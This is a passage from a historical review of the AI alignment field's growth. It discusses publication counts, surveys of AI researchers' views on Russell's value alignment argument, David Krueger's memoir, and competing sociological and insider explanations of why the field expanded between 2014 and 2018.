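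Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, also counted informal work. They collected 707 alignment papers from arXiv, a server where researchers post preprints, and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum. They reported that the number of articles rose from fewer than 20 a year around 2017 to over 400 by 2022.

This greatly exaggerates the growth of research, because three quarters of the articles came from a forum that opened only in 2018. Researchers had written a lot informally before then, much of it on LessWrong and personal blogs. Kirchner and colleagues collected some of that work, including 479 articles from MIRI's website, but left it out of their growth figures. The figure for 2017 also looks low beside the 43 peer-reviewed papers that FLI's grant winners had produced by April of that year, although many of those were not about alignment.

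Forum posts are usually smaller pieces of work than papers, and a few people wrote many of them. Most researchers in the collection had fewer than five articles, but six had more than 60.

The number of preprints, however, dropped sharply after 2019. Kirchner and colleagues suspected that their method caused the drop. They had started from Riedel and Deibel's database, which ended in December 2020, and added newer papers by hand. The two counts therefore share many papers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

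To find papers they had missed, they trained a program to distinguish the 707 alignment papers from 1,679 other papers that the alignment papers cited. They then ran it on arXiv's AI section and added the 4,621 papers that it scored above 75%. With these included, the number of preprints grew as fast as the number of forum posts. But the program was only moderately accurate. Given one alignment paper and one of the cited papers, it scored the alignment paper higher about three times in four. Since the added papers outnumber the original ones by more than six to one, many of them may be ordinary AI research.

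### Theory before experiments

Kirchner and colleagues also grouped the articles by subject without sorting them by hand. They used a language model to convert each article's title and abstract into a list of 768 numbers, so that articles on similar subjects had similar lists. For forum posts without an abstract, they used the opening paragraphs. They then divided the articles into five groups using a standard procedure called k-means. It assigns each article to the nearest of five central points, moves each point to the average of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing.

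The procedure does not name the groups. Kirchner and colleagues did that afterwards, by looking at the most prolific authors and the most frequent words:

| Group | Articles | Most prolific author |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) |
| Value alignment | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) |
| Tool alignment (systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models) | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) |
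| Agent alignment (systems that act in an environment) | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) |
| AI governance | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) |

The sizes are approximate. They add up to 3,201, which is 356 more than the two original sources contained.

Articles on foundations dominated the earliest years, and Kirchner and colleagues called this research the historical origin of the field. This fits the order of the research agendas, since MIRI published its agenda of logical problems 18 months before *Concrete Problems* proposed experiments with cleaning robots. Theoretical work mostly appeared on the forum and applied work mostly on arXiv.

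However, the finding depends partly on what the collection includes. A search for early work now recognised as alignment research will find MIRI and FHI, because they were the ones who described their work in those terms. Earlier experiments on related problems are harder to recognise. Kirchner and colleagues also chose the number of groups, and they acknowledged that articles in the same group may have very different methods or aims.

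### Nine papers in 2019

The main programmes of the leading conferences give a better idea of how much alignment research had reached other machine learning researchers. For a count published in 2026, a language model classified all 55,794 papers that NeurIPS, ICML and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) had accepted since 2019, working from their titles and abstracts. The four classes were AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explanation; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities.

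| Year | AI safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The figures start in 2019, a year after the period when the field was forming, but they are the closest measure of what it had achieved by the end of that period. In 2019, only one in 300 accepted papers was about AI safety, although alignment researchers had been holding workshops at these conferences for three years.

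The count of nine is probably too low. Riedel and Deibel found 92 technical papers for the same year, and they had noticed that some researchers avoid mentioning transformative AI. A language model given only the title and abstract is likely to classify such a paper as general capabilities. The count may also exaggerate later growth, because researchers in 2026 had settled terms for safety work and more reason to use them. But even if the model missed nine out of ten safety papers in 2019, the true share would have been only 3.3%.

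Five of the nine papers from 2019 had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available (16%) had such a link. The known organisations published more papers than before, but most of the growth came from researchers without a visible link to them.

The subjects also differed from those on the forum. The largest were interpretability, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, and methods for training systems to be aligned, with 457. Only 27 papers were about agent foundations, the kind of theory that made up Kirchner and colleagues' largest group, so someone who followed only the main conferences would have seen little of it.

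### Counting by topic

Counts are largest when they include every paper on a relevant subject, whatever the reason for writing it. Juric and colleagues searched three academic databases for terms such as "value alignment", "reward hacking" and "interpretability", and adjusted the searches until about 90% of a sample of results were relevant. They found that research increased markedly from 2015 onwards, with interpretability contributing the most.

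Juric and colleagues' collection was very broad. At least 3,052 articles had "machine learning" as a keyword, and 929 had "fuzzy systems", an older technique for reasoning with imprecise categories. *Expert Systems with Applications* published more of the technical articles than any other journal. Value alignment was growing quickly "from relative obscurity", but it and reward hacking were still among the smaller subjects. They also noted that a considerable amount of interesting work appeared only as preprints or blog posts, which made researchers more likely to reinvent each other's ideas.

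Estimates from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University are even higher. *The state of global AI safety research* estimated that about 30,000 articles related to AI safety appeared between 2017 and 2022, with annual output rising by 315%. Assuming steady growth, that means roughly 3,000 articles in 2018 and 4,000 in 2019. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* later estimated about 45,000 articles for 2018 to 2023. Both reports put safety at only about 2% of AI research.

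These articles cover data poisoning, algorithmic fairness and gender bias, among other subjects. ETO's figures indicate how much research deals with possible harms from AI, but they greatly overstate the amount of work on alignment. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, also from Georgetown, defined AI safety more narrowly, as robustness, interpretability and reward learning. Of these, reward learning is closest to what Russell meant by value alignment.

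Four kinds of work show how the rules lead to such different totals:

| Kind of work | Riedel and Deibel's main count | Kirchner and colleagues | Conference count of 2026 | ETO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A forum post on decision theory for AI | No | Yes | No | Probably not |
| A paper on inverse reinforcement learning that does not mention safety | If transformative AI was the reason for it | If it was on one of their lists | Probably not | Possibly |
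| A paper on protecting image classifiers from attack | Not if the reason was ordinary security | If it was on one of their lists | Often | Yes |
| A paper on fairness in hiring software | No | Probably not | No | Yes |

Among the early papers, those on inverse reinforcement learning are the hardest to classify. Russell's group used the method to study how a machine could learn what people value, but roboticists also used it to teach robots by demonstration. Kirchner and colleagues' group of articles on agent alignment includes 55 by Sergey Levine, who works mainly on robot learning, and 23 by Russell. Two papers may contain nearly the same mathematics and differ only in the researchers' purpose, which may not appear in the abstract.

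## What other AI researchers thought of it

Most AI researchers never wrote a paper on alignment, so counts of papers are little evidence of what they thought of it. Better evidence comes from surveys, public remarks at the time, and the recollections of people who argued with them. Researchers appear more sympathetic in the surveys than in the recollections, partly because the surveys described a fairly mild version of the problem and allowed private answers.

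### How researchers received *Superintelligence*

Many AI researchers first came across the subject in 2014 through news coverage of Bostrom's book. Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates had all voiced concern, but Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) pointed out that none of them was an AI researcher, and collected the views of people who were. It began with Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, who thought the "popular dystopian vision of AI" confused intelligence with autonomy. He thought that being good at solving problems does not give a machine a will of its own.

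Etzioni's point applies to films about rebellious robots but not to Bostrom's paperclip maker, which needs only a task and the ability to plan. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) had already rejected the idea that a machine would have to "wake up" and want to kill people before it became a threat. The article also gave a later estimate for human-level AI than AI scientists tended to. It argued that research should start early because the work would take several decades.

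Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* described how the usual dismissal of AI risk had changed. At first people said that only "random Internet crackpots" believed in the danger. After Hawking, Musk and Gates voiced concern, people said instead that no real expert did. *Popular Science*, for example, reported that genuine AI researchers were not worried about superintelligence, though few of them had yet been asked.

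### Etzioni's poll of AAAI Fellows

*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a 2012–2013 survey that asked four groups of experts mainly when machines would match people. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after machines reached that level. A weakness of the survey was that enthusiasts were more likely to answer. The response rate was 64% among delegates at a conference on artificial general intelligence, compared with 31% overall, and those delegates typically gave earlier dates than the other respondents.

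Etzioni distrusted these results and ran his own poll. In March 2016 AAAI sent one anonymous question on his behalf to 193 of its Fellows, researchers it had honoured for sustained contributions to AI. The question quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we" would achieve it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 Fellows who replied, a response rate of 41%:

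- **In the next 10 years:** 0%
- **In the next 10 to 25 years:** 7.5%
- **In more than 25 years:** 67.5%
- **Never:** 25%

Etzioni reported the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September. He combined the last two groups and, according to BioEdge's summary, concluded that 92% of the Fellows thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The article's subtitle was a stronger claim, that few of the people who should know believed AI was a threat to humanity.

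He had practical reasons for doubting that machines were close. His institute had offered $50,000 for a program that could pass the multiple-choice part of a science exam for 13-year-olds. He told Inverse, an online magazine, that 8,000 teams had competed and none had scored above 60%.

Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll, and he objected to seeing that answer used as evidence that he was not worried. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that Etzioni had not asked about danger, and that Bostrom's case did not depend on superintelligence being near. Bostrom himself thought that surveyed experts gave too little weight to late dates. They added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore climate change if its worst effects are more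 than 25 years away.

Dafoe and Russell then cited Müller and Bostrom's survey, in which more than half of the most-cited AI researchers who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or an existential catastrophe.

Dafoe and Russell were right about the poll. Only the Fellows who answered "never", a quarter of those who replied, had given a reason not to worry about superintelligence. But Dafoe and Russell stretched the numbers too. They suggested that Etzioni could equally have written that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable, although a Fellow who thought it was 1,000 years away would also naturally have chosen "more than 25 years". Their 15% figure combines catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad.

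In his response of 2 November 2016, Etzioni agreed that scientists should assess the risk with data and that the media had misrepresented Bostrom. He also apologised for quoting an anonymous Fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not withdraw his conclusion.

### What machine learning researchers thought of Russell's argument

Dafoe was already working on a better survey, published in 2017 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues). The team wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences, and 352 of them (21%) replied between 3 May and 28 June 2016. *Concrete Problems* came out in the survey's last week.

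AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) showed some respondents an excerpt from Russell's 2014 reply on Edge, which had introduced "the value alignment problem". The excerpt contained his argument about imperfectly aligned utility functions and his claim that capable systems will protect themselves and acquire resources. It ended with the story of King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Respondents were then asked three questions.

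| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Does the argument point at an important problem? | Not a real problem 11%; not important 19%; moderately important 31%; very important 34%; among the most important in the field 5% |
| How valuable is it to work on this today, compared with other problems in AI? | Much less 22%; less 41%; equally 28%; more 7%; much more 1.4% |
| How hard is it, compared with other problems in AI? | Much easier 7%; easier 19%; equally hard 42%; harder 23%; much harder 10% |

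Seventy percent of respondents thought the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on than other problems. AI Impacts, which Katja Grace founded, ran the survey and saw "broad support" for the premises and conclusions of AI safety arguments. That description is fair for the premises but generous for the conclusion that researchers should work on the problem now, because only about one respondent in twelve thought it deserved priority over other work.

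Someone can call a problem important and still not want to work on it. On average, the respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task within 45 years, so many probably thought it was too early to start. Some may also have seen no way to begin.

Even so, support was large compared with the size of the alignment field. If the respondents were typical, about 137 of the 1,634 authors thought the problem more valuable to work on than others in AI. That is several times the 15 to 35 people researching alignment full-time that year. A shortage of jobs, supervisors and clear research questions must have held some of them back, along with the difficulty of changing fields.

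Grace and colleagues also asked about AI safety research in general, which they defined broadly enough to include interpretability, formal verification and policy. Of the respondents, 48% wanted society to give it more priority and about 12% wanted less. The 48% could include people who only wanted more reliable software.

### The same questions in 2022 and 2023

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022, with 738 replies, and again in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which went to researchers who had published in six venues instead of two and got 2,778 replies, a 15% response rate. This round again put Russell's argument to some respondents.

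| | 2016 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important | 39% | 54% |
| It is harder than other problems in AI | 33% | 57% |
| Society should give AI safety research more priority | 48% | 70% |
| Median probability of an outcome as bad as human extinction | 5% | 5% |

Researchers surveyed in 2023 saw the problem as more important and much harder than those surveyed in 2016 did. The 2023 survey drew on more venues, but this does not explain the change, because researchers who had published at NeurIPS and ICML gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. The respondents in the two years were mostly different people, so the surveys do not show whether researchers changed their minds or newcomers arrived with different opinions.

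Support for safety research in general rose only slightly between 2022 and 2023, so most of the increase came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Grace ran no survey rounds between 2016 and 2022, so the series doesn't show how much opinion had changed by 2018.

Respondents in 2023 still did not generally think it more valuable to work on Russell's problem than on other problems, and their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2016. Fifty-five percent thought that people's concerns about future AI were due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research.

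Grace ran a fourth round in 2024, but its results had not appeared by October 2025. A different survey suggests that opinion has moved further since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In 2023, 35% of Grace's respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. The questions are too different for an exact comparison.

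### How far to trust the surveys

The usual complaint about these surveys is that most people invited to take them did not answer. One critic argued that researchers unconcerned about AI risk might not have opened the 2023 survey, and would have answered differently if they had.

In October 2025, Grace replied to such criticism in *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and 95% of the people who answered one question reached the end, so few can have left because questions about extinction annoyed them. She also looked at respondents who had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate for the probability of human extinction or something similarly severe was 5%, the same as everyone else's.

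This is good evidence against the suspicion that the 5% came from worried people. But it also shows that many respondents had hardly thought about the subject before estimating the chance of human extinction, which makes the number less useful as expert opinion.

Grace and colleagues compared respondents to their 2016 survey with 399 researchers who had not replied. They called the differences small, but the non-respondents had more citations on average (4,528 versus 2,741) and more years in the field (11.1 versus 8.6). The survey therefore somewhat under-represents senior researchers, who decided what students worked on. Seniority made no clear difference to forecasts of when machines would overtake people, but the paper does not show whether it affected opinions of Russell's argument.

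The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016, the researchers asked some people how likely it was that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people within 20 years. They asked others the same question about every occupation, after first asking about particular jobs such as truck driver and surgeon. The median answer was 10% for tasks and 0.01% for occupations, although the two events are nearly the same.

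The questions about Russell's argument have their own slant. Respondents read a persuasive case from a famous researcher, with no objections to it, and then had three ways to call the problem important and two to deny that it was. But when AI researchers answered an open question in another recent survey about what one thing worried them most about AI, only 3% prioritized existential risks. Most researchers would agree that the problem matters once someone has explained it, but few think of it unprompted.

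### Krueger's recollections

David Krueger, a co-organiser of the 2017 workshop on aligned AI, began studying deep learning at the University of Montreal in 2013. In a memoir published in several parts in 2026, when he was a professor there, he writes that he had gone into the field largely because he feared human extinction. He expected to find that the experts had good reasons not to worry, looked forward to AI replacing humanity, or had not really thought about it. He found that mostly they had not thought about it.

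Krueger divides the following years into three periods. In the first, around the publication of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, researchers mocked him and called him crazy. When a fellow student asked over drinks what would happen after superhuman AI arrived, he answered that it would "eat the earth", and everyone stared at him. He recalls that the coverage of the book annoyed nearly all AI researchers, but he thinks it helped, because having to defend themselves in public made them discuss the subject.

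From about 2016, other AI researchers became polite about alignment work. Krueger credits *Concrete Problems* and the first workshop on safety at a leading machine learning conference for the change. When he told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would reply "That's cool", describe their own work on computer vision, and show no further interest. He writes that it felt as though they thought he belonged to a cult.

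Before 2020, one observer met several students at every conference who wanted to work on alignment but whose professors had told them it was a waste of time. Professional interest began around 2020 with large language models. These models were very capable, but getting them to do what a user wanted took skill, so alignment methods became commercially valuable. Afterwards, the standard view was that the problem was real but not an existential risk.

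### Checking the memoir against the record

Krueger reprints one long email from the first period. Bengio, one of his supervisors, had played down the danger on Radio Canada and sent the broadcast to the research group, along with an article critical of FLI's open letter. Krueger mentions Musk's $10 million in his reply, so he wrote it after mid-January 2015.

The email only partly supports the memoir. It confirms that Krueger argued for the concern early and in front of his supervisor. He agreed more with the "alarmists", "although certainly not entirely", and complained that FLI's research priorities lacked urgency, probably to win wider support. But he also wrote that the study of these risks was "rapidly evolving into a reputable scientific field". That seems inconsistent with the memoir's account that virtually everyone was mocking him for it, though he may have been describing the field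 favorably to persuade his colleagues.

By Krueger's count, the email started a discussion of 66 replies, including 21 from him and 11 from Bengio. With that many replies, Bengio was not simply laughing at his student. Krueger reprints none of Bengio's messages, so his memory is the only evidence for Bengio's remark about people who "read too much science fiction", or for his argument that whales have bigger brains than people without being superintelligent. The remark about fiction is at least believable. In the 2016 survey, 74 researchers described what they thought were the public's most important misunderstandings of AI, and seven of them blamed fiction.

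Krueger is too hard on Andrew Ng. He remembers Ng comparing the worry to overpopulation on Mars, and summarises Ng's position as "You're wasting your time". Ng did say something similar at NIPS in 2015 but, as Krakovna reported, he also thought somebody should work on long-term safety. He was closer than the memoir suggests to the view Krueger attributes to Bengio a little later, that the concern was valid and a few people should study it, but other problems were more pressing.

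Other witnesses support the account of polite indifference. At the White House workshop of June 2016, Richard Mallah's talk on specifying values drew no questions. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency*, Nicholas Carlini remembers a dinner that OpenAI held to discuss the dangers of GPT-2, its 2019 language model. He attended for Google because he thought OpenAI's caution was unreasonable and wanted to say so. He now thinks he was right about GPT-2, which did no harm, but only because it was so incompetent. He also thinks the people worried about its successors had the better argument.

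Krueger's date for the final change looks too early. The memoir describes 2022 as the year when extinction risk became mainstream among AI researchers and "the heart had gone out of the haters and skeptics". But in April 2023, Krueger (2023) wrote in *Facing AI extinction* that many researchers still "downplay this concern", and asked why more experts were not speaking up. Grace's surveys also show no sudden change around then, since the median probability of extinction hardly moved.

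Krueger told the story differently to a Canadian parliamentary committee. He testified that extinction had been a taboo topic for most of his time in the field and that researchers feared for their careers if they raised it. This testimony and the memoir's account of polite strangers could both be true if colleagues respected safety research but did not want to hear what had motivated it. Krueger does say that the version of AI safety the field accepted left out extinction.

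He has a stake in how the story turns out. He initiated the 2023 public statement on extinction risk and, according to the podcast For Humanity, has founded a nonprofit, Evitable, to campaign on the issue. A story of early mockery followed by vindication helps that campaign. To his credit, he corrects himself. In one part of the memoir he implied that Russell began speaking out after *Superintelligence* appeared, and in the next he moved the date back to a 2013 panel. He also believed he was the first person to enter AI mainly because of extinction risk, until he learned that Owain Evans had done so a couple of years earlier.

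### Who changed their minds

According to Krueger, the three best-known researchers in deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, played down the danger in the mid-2010s. In May 2023 Hinton and Bengio signed the statement Krueger had initiated, which said that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Two years later Bengio co-chaired AAAI's first track on alignment.

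LeCun did not change his mind. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) cites him as a prominent researcher who puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. He had nevertheless signed FLI's open letter in 2015, when he headed Facebook's AI research.

Etzioni remained a sceptic, but he later came to propose that people watch for the danger. According to notes in *New article from Oren Etzioni*, he wrote about how to tell whether AI was "about to destroy civilization" and suggested warning signs, such as fully self-driving cars, AI doctors, and programs that formulate their own learning problems.

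### What "recognised" could mean by 2018

Histories of the field often describe alignment as "recognised" by 2018, which could mean that other AI researchers tolerated the work, respected it as research, or shared the concern behind it.

Other AI researchers certainly tolerated alignment research. Conference organisers provided rooms for it, Ng thought somebody should do it, and even Krueger, who had every reason to remember insults, reports that people were mostly courteous after 2016.

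Respect for alignment research varied among AI researchers. In the 2016 survey, 39% of machine learning authors rated Russell's problem at least very important, and by the end of 2017 NIPS had selected papers on value alignment for talks. But reviewers judge a paper's methods and results, and can admire those without caring about its motivation. If Krueger remembers correctly, professors were still telling their students that alignment was a waste of time. This is plausible, since most survey respondents thought other problems were more valuable to work on.

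There is little sign that most researchers shared the concern. In a 2016 survey, the median respondent put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%. But respondents ranked work on preventing such an outcome below other problems in their field, so they probably did not firmly believe that estimate.

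## Studies of the community, and rival explanations of its growth

By 2018 most AI researchers tolerated work on alignment without sharing the concern behind it, so their approval does not explain why the field grew. Social scientists have tried to explain its growth by the community's recruitment, funding and beliefs, while members of the field tend to emphasize its arguments and the progress of AI.

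### Forums, forecasts and prizes

The best-known study, *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed and colleagues, 2024), describes the people who work on AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Effective altruism and longtermism unite the group. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to use evidence to do the most good with their money and careers. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should count for much more in today's decisions.

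Ahmed and colleagues looked at four activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They give the example of an imaginary computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows debates on a forum, and decides to pursue a career in reducing AI risks. The student takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers on the same forum. The student then realises that one community has informed all these decisions, and that it increasingly influences companies, universities and governments.

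Interviewed by Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Shazeda Ahmed said the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the community. Some of his fund's grants freed computer science professors from a semester's teaching. The professors saw these as ordinary grants and did not look into the ideas behind them. Her colleagues had also seen people on forums suggest leaving out or playing down a project's links to effective altruism.

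Bankman-Fried's money came too late to explain the growth before 2018, but most of the four activities already existed on a smaller scale. LessWrong was well established, Katja Grace was surveying researchers about the future of AI, and MIRI and CFAR ran a summer programme.

The study's main limitation is that it examines only one community. Other young fields also have their own jargon, meetings and job advice, so the study cannot show that this one is unusually closed. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) uses the study to warn of "monoculture" and heavy reliance on reputation, and proposes disclosure rules that would let outsiders check the community's claims. But *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on 17 interviews with safety experts, found more disagreement among them than outsiders might expect.

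Ahmed's paper appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday*. The issue's editors had gathered work on power in AI that was having trouble finding a publisher, and they told Hendrix that contributors helped review one another's papers. Earlier reviewers had found some of the papers too negative about the community, and the editors wanted to correct for that. But using contributors as reviewers also meant that the reviewers probably sympathised with the argument.

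### The argument about eugenics

The same issue contains the most hostile account of the field's origins, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, by the AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024). Torres spent ten years in the movement, working largely on AI safety, before becoming its critic. "TESCREAL" stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism (the culture that grew up around LessWrong), effective altruism and longtermism.

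Gebru and Torres argue that these overlapping ideologies motivate the race to build AGI, and that the ideologies' values come from the twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics movement. They find the eugenicists' racism, classism and ableism still widespread among people who want to build AGI, and say that the language of "safety" helps those people evade accountability. They would prefer researchers to work on systems for defined tasks, for which it is possible to develop safety protocols.

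Torres told Hendrix that readers also misunderstand what the movement means by "existential risk". Its writers count a permanent failure to reach humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, and they include radically enhanced descendants in "humanity". By these definitions, a decision never to create such descendants could be an existential catastrophe. *Homo sapiens* could also disappear without humanity going extinct, as long as the descendants survived.

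Some of the links that Gebru and Torres describe are easy to confirm. MIRI began as an attempt to hasten the singularity, and Bostrom is a transhumanist. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, MIRI's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor.

The movement's intellectual history is not enough to support the conclusion about present attitudes. Torres accepts that many people at AI companies reject these ideologies or are unaware of them. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label is informative. It fits some of the most important contributors badly. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* traces the fear of uncontrollable machines to Norbert Wiener, who came to it through the study of feedback and control, and Stuart Russell came to it through mainstream AI.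 A researcher's intellectual background also has no bearing on whether a technical safeguard, such as a shutdown button, works.

*Whose Safety?* repeated the charge about eugenics in November 2026. It also made an independent complaint that AI companies write their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks without democratic deliberation or consultation with the affected communities.

### The history that insiders tell

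Burden and colleagues describe the same history as speculation "maturing" into a rigorous discipline. They divide it into three eras. Before 2000, writers mostly speculated. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others then reasoned more formally about machines that maximise expected value. After *Superintelligence*, researchers ran experiments and questioned the earlier arguments.

Ben Garfinkel objected to instrumental convergence, the claim that machines with very different goals will all seek resources and protect themselves. He argued that even if most possible AI systems would seek power, developers might choose one that doesn't. Similarly, most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but aeroplanes fly with them all closed because engineers choose that combination. Eric Drexler questioned another assumption, that advanced AI will be a single general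 agent. He expected a large collection of services, each with a limited task and limited resources.

Burden and colleagues conclude that the case for existential risk survives these objections, because each disputed premise is either unnecessary or still plausible. They welcome the scrutiny and ask for more. Such scrutiny is a kind of progress that a study of forums and prizes is not designed to detect. However, much of it came after 2018, and several of the critics, such as Paul Christiano, belonged to the field.

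The two histories often describe the same thing differently. Burden and colleagues credit online communities with giving the field a standard vocabulary, while Ahmed and colleagues describe forums as one way a community maintains itself and spreads its beliefs. Both can be right, since people can learn a sound argument from friends and then accept a grant to work on it. The histories conflict only on how much the field would have grown on its arguments alone.

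### Why it grew between 2014 and 2018

Burden and colleagues suggest that the publicity around *Superintelligence*, including praise from Bill Gates and Elon Musk, may have helped research and funding grow. The effect on donors is fairly clear. Musk gave FLI $10 million within months of the book's publication. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell who later ran Open Philanthropy, declined to recommend a grant to MIRI in 2011 but later changed his mind about the subject, citing the book and FLI's open letter as reasons.

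Publicity probably did more to bring in money than to win over AI researchers. Krueger recalls that the coverage annoyed nearly all of them, and one person at the 2016 White House workshop suspected that it had made them less receptive.

Other researchers treat funding as the main explanation for the field's growth. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott (2025), in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value*, compared how effective altruists chose to support work on tropical diseases, laboratory-grown meat and AI safety. For AI safety, they used 46 interviews from 2016 to 2021 with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, and conducted 15 more. They found that effective altruists usually ranked causes by importance, neglect and the chance of making progress, but for AI safety relied heavily on intuition and on the enormous value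 that success might have for future people.

Karnofsky's change of mind illustrates this. In 2011 he knew little about AI, so he looked to people who should have known more, and few of them endorsed MIRI's mission. He later concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and MIRI's staff. He then stopped treating the lack of expert support as evidence against the cause.

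A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he researched AI safety he would "stop getting funding" and could not support as many students. Grants could remove that obstacle, but money does not explain why a graduate student changed his mind about AI safety. He said the arguments had seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. His view changed after he thought about the moral importance of future people.

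Campos and Schiff say the importance of Open Philanthropy's funding is hard to overstate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously, and had created a supply of people for AI companies, universities and government. Most of that money came after 2018, and the whole field spent only about $6.6 million in 2016. Philanthropy also did not pay for DeepMind's safety researchers.

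Even donors disagree about what their money achieved. When OpenAI was still a nonprofit, Open Philanthropy gave it $30 million. Campos and Schiff report that some people in the field think this helped OpenAI speed up AI and so increased the danger. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have raised the money elsewhere, and that the grant may have bought some influence in favour of safety. Nobody can know what would have happened without the grant, and the same difficulty affects every claim about what philanthropy did for alignment.

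Campos and Schiff also credit the recasting of the concern as ordinary machine learning research, with *Concrete Problems* as their main example. In 2015 and 2016, they write, leadership passed from MIRI's circle to people such as Dario Amodei, Christiano and Karnofsky, who were less pessimistic about the technical problems and expected AI to improve gradually. If that was right, researchers could learn from the systems they already had. (Some of the chapter's dates need checking: it puts the founding of FHI two years too early and Bostrom's book one year too early.)

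Recasting alignment as a set of machine learning problems best explains how it got into mainstream conferences, because researchers could then discuss reward hacking without mentioning superintelligence. It cannot explain how the growth began, because the open letter, FLI's grants and the founding of OpenAI all came before *Concrete Problems*. Some of the later growth may also have been relabeling, since a student already working on safe exploration could join the field just by citing an alignment paper.

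An insider's critical history, *What just happened?*, argues that the field lost its independence by taking this approach. It says "pragmatic" alignment research helped the three leading AGI companies to advance in the name of safety, until the distinction between alignment and making AI more capable lost most of its meaning. Learning from human preferences, for example, began as alignment research and became a standard part of training chatbots. If the argument is right, other researchers accepted alignment partly because it was useful for building better products.

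The fourth explanation is progress in deep learning. Burden and colleagues say it served, with Bostrom's book, as "a rallying cry for research talent and funding", and that it gave people a clearer idea of what advanced AI might look like. Before about 2012, the computing power used to train leading systems doubled roughly every two years. Their chapter gives two doubling times for the years that followed, 3.4 months in the text and 5.7 months in a chart. In Puerto Rico in 2015, Bart Selman had also credited progress in machine perception with changing his colleagues' minds.

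Progress in deep learning explains the timing of the field's growth well, and the experiments of 2017 would have been impossible without it. But every AI researcher saw this progress, and very few took up alignment. It made powerful AI easier to imagine, but it didn't make alignment the obvious concern, and many people alarmed by the same systems worried about discrimination or surveillance instead.

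The dates and testimony suggest that these causes influenced different people. Progress in deep learning made AI researchers more willing to listen, publicity attracted donors, donors paid for positions that universities would not have funded, and *Concrete Problems* gave newcomers respectable work to do. Nobody has measured how much each contributed, and doing so would be hard because the field was small and all four changed within about four years.

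### AI safety and AI ethics

People who worried about discrimination and surveillance formed a separate field, AI ethics, which concentrates on harm from systems already in use. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) dates the formal beginnings of both fields to the mid-2010s. The two fields shared some meetings at first, such as AAAI's ethics workshops, where MIRI's researchers spoke alongside people who studied the social effects of AI.

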